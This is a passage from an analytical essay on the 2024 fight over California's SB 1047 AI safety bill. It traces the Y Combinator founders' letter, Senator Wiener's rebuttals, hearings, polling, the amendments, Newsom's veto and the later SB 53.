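Wiener presented the open-source advisory committee and the board seat as protections. Andreessen Horowitz correctly replied that neither freed an open model from any requirement, and added that courts might use the advisory committee's guidelines to judge what was reasonable. It also warned that startups could suddenly lose a model they relied on if the Attorney General had it shut down. That risk was greater for customers of closed models, because a startup with its own copy of a model's weights could have kept running it.

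### How the thresholds have aged

Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer whose best model in mid-2024 had taken 3×10^25 operations to train would have passed 10^26 in about ten months and reached 5×10^26 by mid-2026. The founders were right that models would soon exceed a threshold chosen to be above all existing ones.

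California kept the computing threshold anyway in SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill of 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis, the bill applies to anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of what the training cost. But the heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. An earlier draft set the cutoff at $100 million. Smaller developers must publish a simpler report on each model and report critical safety incidents.

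SB 53's revenue test protects startups more directly than SB 1047 did. A startup with no revenue that spent $174 million on one training run would have had all the duties of SB 1047, but it has only the lighter ones under SB 53. SB 53 also covers some companies that SB 1047 would not have, such as one that reaches 10^26 operations for $60 million.

SB 53 also avoids several of the disputes over SB 1047. Under its definition, a foundation model must be designed for general use, which excludes even a very large recommendation algorithm. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement. The Department of Technology can only recommend new thresholds to the Legislature, so no regulator can lower them on its own.

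## How did the letter spread, who answered it, and did it change the bill?

Politico reported the founders' letter on 21 June. Silicon Republic covered it the following Monday, and ITPro also reported on it. Within days, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published its own open letter. From the New World listed the founders' letter among the signs of a broad revolt, along with a statement from the AI Alliance, a group of AI companies and university laboratories. Reporters were still citing the founders' letter in August, when The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) discussed it alongside letters from Meta and Google and said it went "even further".

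The founders probably didn't invent the claim about jail. Politico's first report already described it as an argument "parroted across the internet". Andreessen Horowitz's Q&A with Anjney Midha, dated 19 June, had a narrower version, in which a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state regulator. That was close to the truth. In the founders' letter, made public two days later, the offense had become a failure to anticipate misuse. Somebody on social media may have made that change first, but the founders put it in a letter with more than 140 names under it, and Wiener and several journalists later quoted the sentence. By mid-August the claim had changed again, and critics were warning that founders could go to jail for innocent paperwork mistakes, according to Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*.

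### Wiener's replies and the July hearing

Wiener was polite at first. He told Politico that he had great respect for Tan and Y Combinator but that their position rested on inaccuracies. He called the prison claim "completely and utterly untrue".

Wiener's open letter of 1 July was much sharper. He began by praising Y Combinator and a16z as "respected, talented organizations", then went through their statements one at a time, several of them under headings that began "False claim". He called the statement about jail "irresponsible" and "a scare tactic". He complained more than once that neither organization had sent him detailed proposals or said how else the state should reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The closest thing to an alternative he quoted from the founders was a call for a more "balanced approach". A few days later he compared the dispute to the gang war in *West Side Story*.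 "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," he said in an interview that Goldman (2024) reported in Fortune's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*.

Ash Kalra, chair of the judiciary committee and one of the people the founders had written to, told the committee's hearing on 2 July that he had read Wiener's six-page reply and found it "very thorough". He added that the bill struck the appropriate balance. According to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), a lobbyist registered a16z's opposition, but nobody spoke for Y Combinator.

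The founders' arguments came up anyway. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce said developers would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, that a model would not lead to certain outcomes, whatever other people did with it. She compared this to making an engine designer certify that nobody could ever build a dangerous car around the engine. Wiener answered that the state holds a reckless pilot responsible for a crash and still requires the manufacturer to design the plane safely. He asked opponents to stop saying that the bill would send developers to prison. He also repeated his mistake about enforcement, telling one member that the Attorney General could sue only after catastrophic harm.

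That member was Joe Patterson, a Republican who had also attended the privacy committee's hearing two weeks earlier. He said people from all over the world had since contacted him about the bill by email, text message and Facebook. He liked the idea of testing models but worried that heavy penalties would drive investment away. Patterson also asked what Governor Gavin Newsom thought. Wiener said he couldn't speak for Newsom, and pointed out that the Legislature hadn't overridden a veto in almost half a century. Opponents could therefore still stop the bill by persuading Newsom to veto it, even if the Legislature passed it.

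### Tan and the event at Y Combinator

Tan wrote on X in June that the bill would have "an intense chilling effect for AI in California", according to *Will California's Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?*, a San Francisco Chronicle article republished by Government Technology. When somebody posted a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes catastrophic AI risks very seriously, Tan replied dismissively, "EA just doing EA things."

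The bill did have ties to the movement. Goldman reports that Open Philanthropy, a funder closely associated with the movement, supported the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization co-sponsored the bill. But the remark was a poor description of the whole coalition. Another sponsor, Economic Security California, belonged to a progressive network concerned with sharing the benefits of AI, and the service workers' union SEIU spoke in favor of the bill at the July hearing. The remark also didn't address anything in the bill's text.

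In July, Y Combinator invited Wiener to its San Francisco headquarters for an event on AI regulation, together with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, the Justice Department's antitrust chief. Tan sat in the front row while Wiener spoke, but the two did not debate the bill. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made a surprise appearance to oppose the bill. He said that if makers of electric motors had to ensure that nobody used their products illegally, "I would stop making electric motors." The Chamber of Commerce had made a similar comparison, and both were flawed because the bill did not require such a guarantee.

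Founders also questioned Wiener. Jeremy Nixon, who ran the startup Omniscience AI, asked whether the bill might discourage companies from releasing models, as he said European rules had done. Wiener thought this unlikely because his bill was much narrower than the European Union's law. He said he was open to abolishing the proposed Frontier Model Division, and reminded the audience that the exodus technology companies had predicted over California's 2018 privacy law never happened. Khan would not comment on the bill but spoke in favor of openness in AI, partly because training a model from scratch costs billions of dollars.

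Tan said afterwards that he still disagreed with Wiener. He worried that the bill would make it harder for founders to build new AI tools through Y Combinator.

Wiener had also told the founders that California should act because he had no confidence that the federal government would. Many opponents disagreed. TechNet, a trade group whose members included Google, Meta and OpenAI, said federal officials were already dealing with AI safety appropriately. Those efforts depended heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, supported the bill, arguing that a later administration could rescind an order more easily than a state law. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

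### Supporters, including some founders

The bill's sponsors mostly attributed the backlash to the industry's habits. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organization that co-sponsored it, told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech". Hendrycks thought venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". This was unkind to people who had objected to particular clauses, but Tan's response to the veto gave it some support. He welcomed the veto in September even though lawmakers had removed the perjury clause in August.

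Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, was the founders' most persistent critic in the press. *Lies and deception*, which he co-wrote, calls the sentence about jail "flatly untrue". In an article of his own, Lovely asked how a startup could afford a model costing over $100 million but not the safety work that went with it. That's a good question, but it doesn't address the founders' worry about losing access to other companies' models. *Lies and deception* also treats the fear about shutdowns and open-source AI as simply false, although the June wording left some room for doubt. The piece is nearly all about a16z and gives the founders' letter one paragraph.

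Some founders backed the bill. Ari Kagan, who had founded the startup Momentum, spoke for it at the July hearing, where he also represented Economic Security California. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the companies Imbue, Magic.dev and Notion as supporters.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, disputed that the bill would hurt startups. It argued in its letter that leaving the safety of AI systems entirely to the businesses that build applications on them would be "unrealistic and crippling." By this argument, the founders' own principle works against them, because a startup selling an application sits between the person who abuses a model and the model's developer. If the developer owes no duty, an injured customer has more reason to sue the startup. The supporters were still far fewer than the 140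 or more who signed Y Combinator's letter. The companies named in the post were also not typical of those signatories, since Imbue and Magic.dev were training models themselves.

### What voters thought

Supporters also cited public opinion. The Center for AI Safety had commissioned a poll of 800 likely California voters, conducted between 18 and 22 May, a month before the founders' letter. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reports that 77 percent of respondents supported the proposal and 55 percent of all respondents supported it strongly.

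The interviewers described a proposal requiring companies that develop the most powerful AI systems to test them for safety risks before release. If a test showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid, the company "must add reasonable safeguards", and the Attorney General could hold it accountable for failing to. The description included no argument against the idea and didn't mention perjury, shutdowns, startups or open-source models. Few people seem likely to oppose a proposal described this way. After hearing more about its core provisions, 82 percent were in favor. The Economic Security Project later presented the 77 percent as support for "the bill", which overstates what the question measured.

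The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, wrote a September survey question with Dean Ball, a critic of such polls who opposed the bill. The question named SB 1047 and gave both sides' arguments, including the danger to open-source AI. In the resulting poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62 percent of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. The fairer wording probably accounts for much of the drop from 77 percent support in an earlier poll, although the bill had also changed by then and the two surveys reached people differently.

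### From the August amendments to the veto

On 15 August the Assembly's appropriations committee passed the bill with extensive amendments, which removed the perjury clause, softened the rules on penalties and shutdowns, and abolished the Frontier Model Division. Opposition to the bill changed little. Four days later a group of California's members of Congress wrote to the Assembly's speaker. They thanked Wiener and the Assembly for the added flexibility and clarity, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

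The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 and the Senate approved the amended version 29 to 9, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, an account drawn from anonymous supporters. Only one senator had voted against it in May. Wiener lost some votes to the opposition campaign, but far too few to stop the bill.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He shared one of the founders' objections, which concerned the bill's threshold. They had argued that a fixed number of operations might not capture the risks of future models. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to a threshold based on cost and computing, and warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. But the founders feared that the bill would reach too far, into small companies and everyday software, whereas Newsom thought that covering only the largest models could give the public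 "a false sense of security".

He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, and ignored whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting. His point was about trivial uses of very large models, while the founders' somewhat similar line about "pedestrian software" was about ordinary programs that were never large. His view is closer to that of Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of the startup Kentaurus AI, who told Goldman that legislators should regulate particular uses, such as self-driving cars or cloning a voice for a scam.

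Newsom did not mention jail, startups, open-source AI or companies leaving the state in his message, though he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting, wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted", and said a California-only law might well be justified. Taken at face value, his message suggested that he would sign a different safety bill.

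Astral Codex Ten doubted that Newsom's stated view about small models was sincere, and suggested that nobody in the world really held it. That goes too far, since the privacy committee had considered that models below the threshold might become dangerous. But the bill's leading opponents had not been asking Newsom to regulate more companies.

### How much did the letter matter?

If the letter changed the bill, the most likely change was the removal of the perjury clause. The founders attacked the clause in June, the claim that developers could go to jail became the best-known objection to the bill, and the clause was gone by mid-August. But the Chamber of Commerce and a16z had attacked it too, and Wiener may simply have dropped it because it caused him a lot of trouble and added little to the bill.

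Other changes have a clearer origin. In July, Anthropic sent Wiener a detailed letter offering support if he amended the bill. It asked him to drop the Frontier Model Division and to move away from enforcement before harm occurred. Lovely reported that Wiener liked most of the proposals but was reluctant about the second. The August amendments abolished the division and met much of the request on enforcement. Y Combinator, by contrast, had sent Wiener no detailed proposals as of 1 July. A letter criticizing a bill gives a legislator less to work with than a list of amendments, and the founders' central demand, that developers not be held responsible for other people's misuse, was not adopted.

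The letter's effect on the veto is harder to judge because so many people were pressing Newsom. White and Korte's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) names Tan among the wealthy investors who fought the bill, alongside Marc Andreessen and Ron Conway, a longtime Newsom supporter. Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, as did Representative Zoe Lofgren, who personally lobbied state lawmakers, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who was close to Newsom. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* adds that a16z hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist. White and Korte mention the July event at Y Combinator but not the founders' letter.

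*Lies and deception* traces one route, which did not involve the letter, by which arguments reached the governor's circle. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher, repeated the claim about shutdowns in an article for Fortune. Pelosi cited Li and several members of Congress in her statement against the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and those members in its own statement.

Newsom's doubts predated the letter. At a conference in May, he warned lawmakers against overregulating AI and chasing "a shiny object". In September he did not sound entirely decided. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quoted him as saying of the bill that "it depends on who the last person on the call was". That favored people who could get him on the phone, and Conway and Pelosi were much better placed to do so than 140 founders.

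The best argument that the letter mattered is that it helped make the opposition look local and broad. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with "that much organized local opposition". Without founders, that opposition would have consisted largely of big technology companies and rich investors, who attract less sympathy. The letter probably helped a little, but Newsom would very likely have vetoed the bill without it. Tan said he was grateful to the governor. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", in a statement quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

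### The claim about jail in 2025

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced a group of experts, including Li, to work on guardrails for AI. Wiener based much of SB 53 on their report. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, published in September 2025, describes how the industry's complaints changed with the bill. Opponents now objected to needless paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of differing state laws, mostly in private meetings with Wiener's office. The article quotes neither Tan nor Y Combinator on SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

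The same article calls the jail claim a misleading argument by SB 1047's opponents and lists a16z, Y Combinator and the Chamber of Progress (a technology trade group) together. This obscures who said what, because a16z's June 2024 post had made only the narrower claim.
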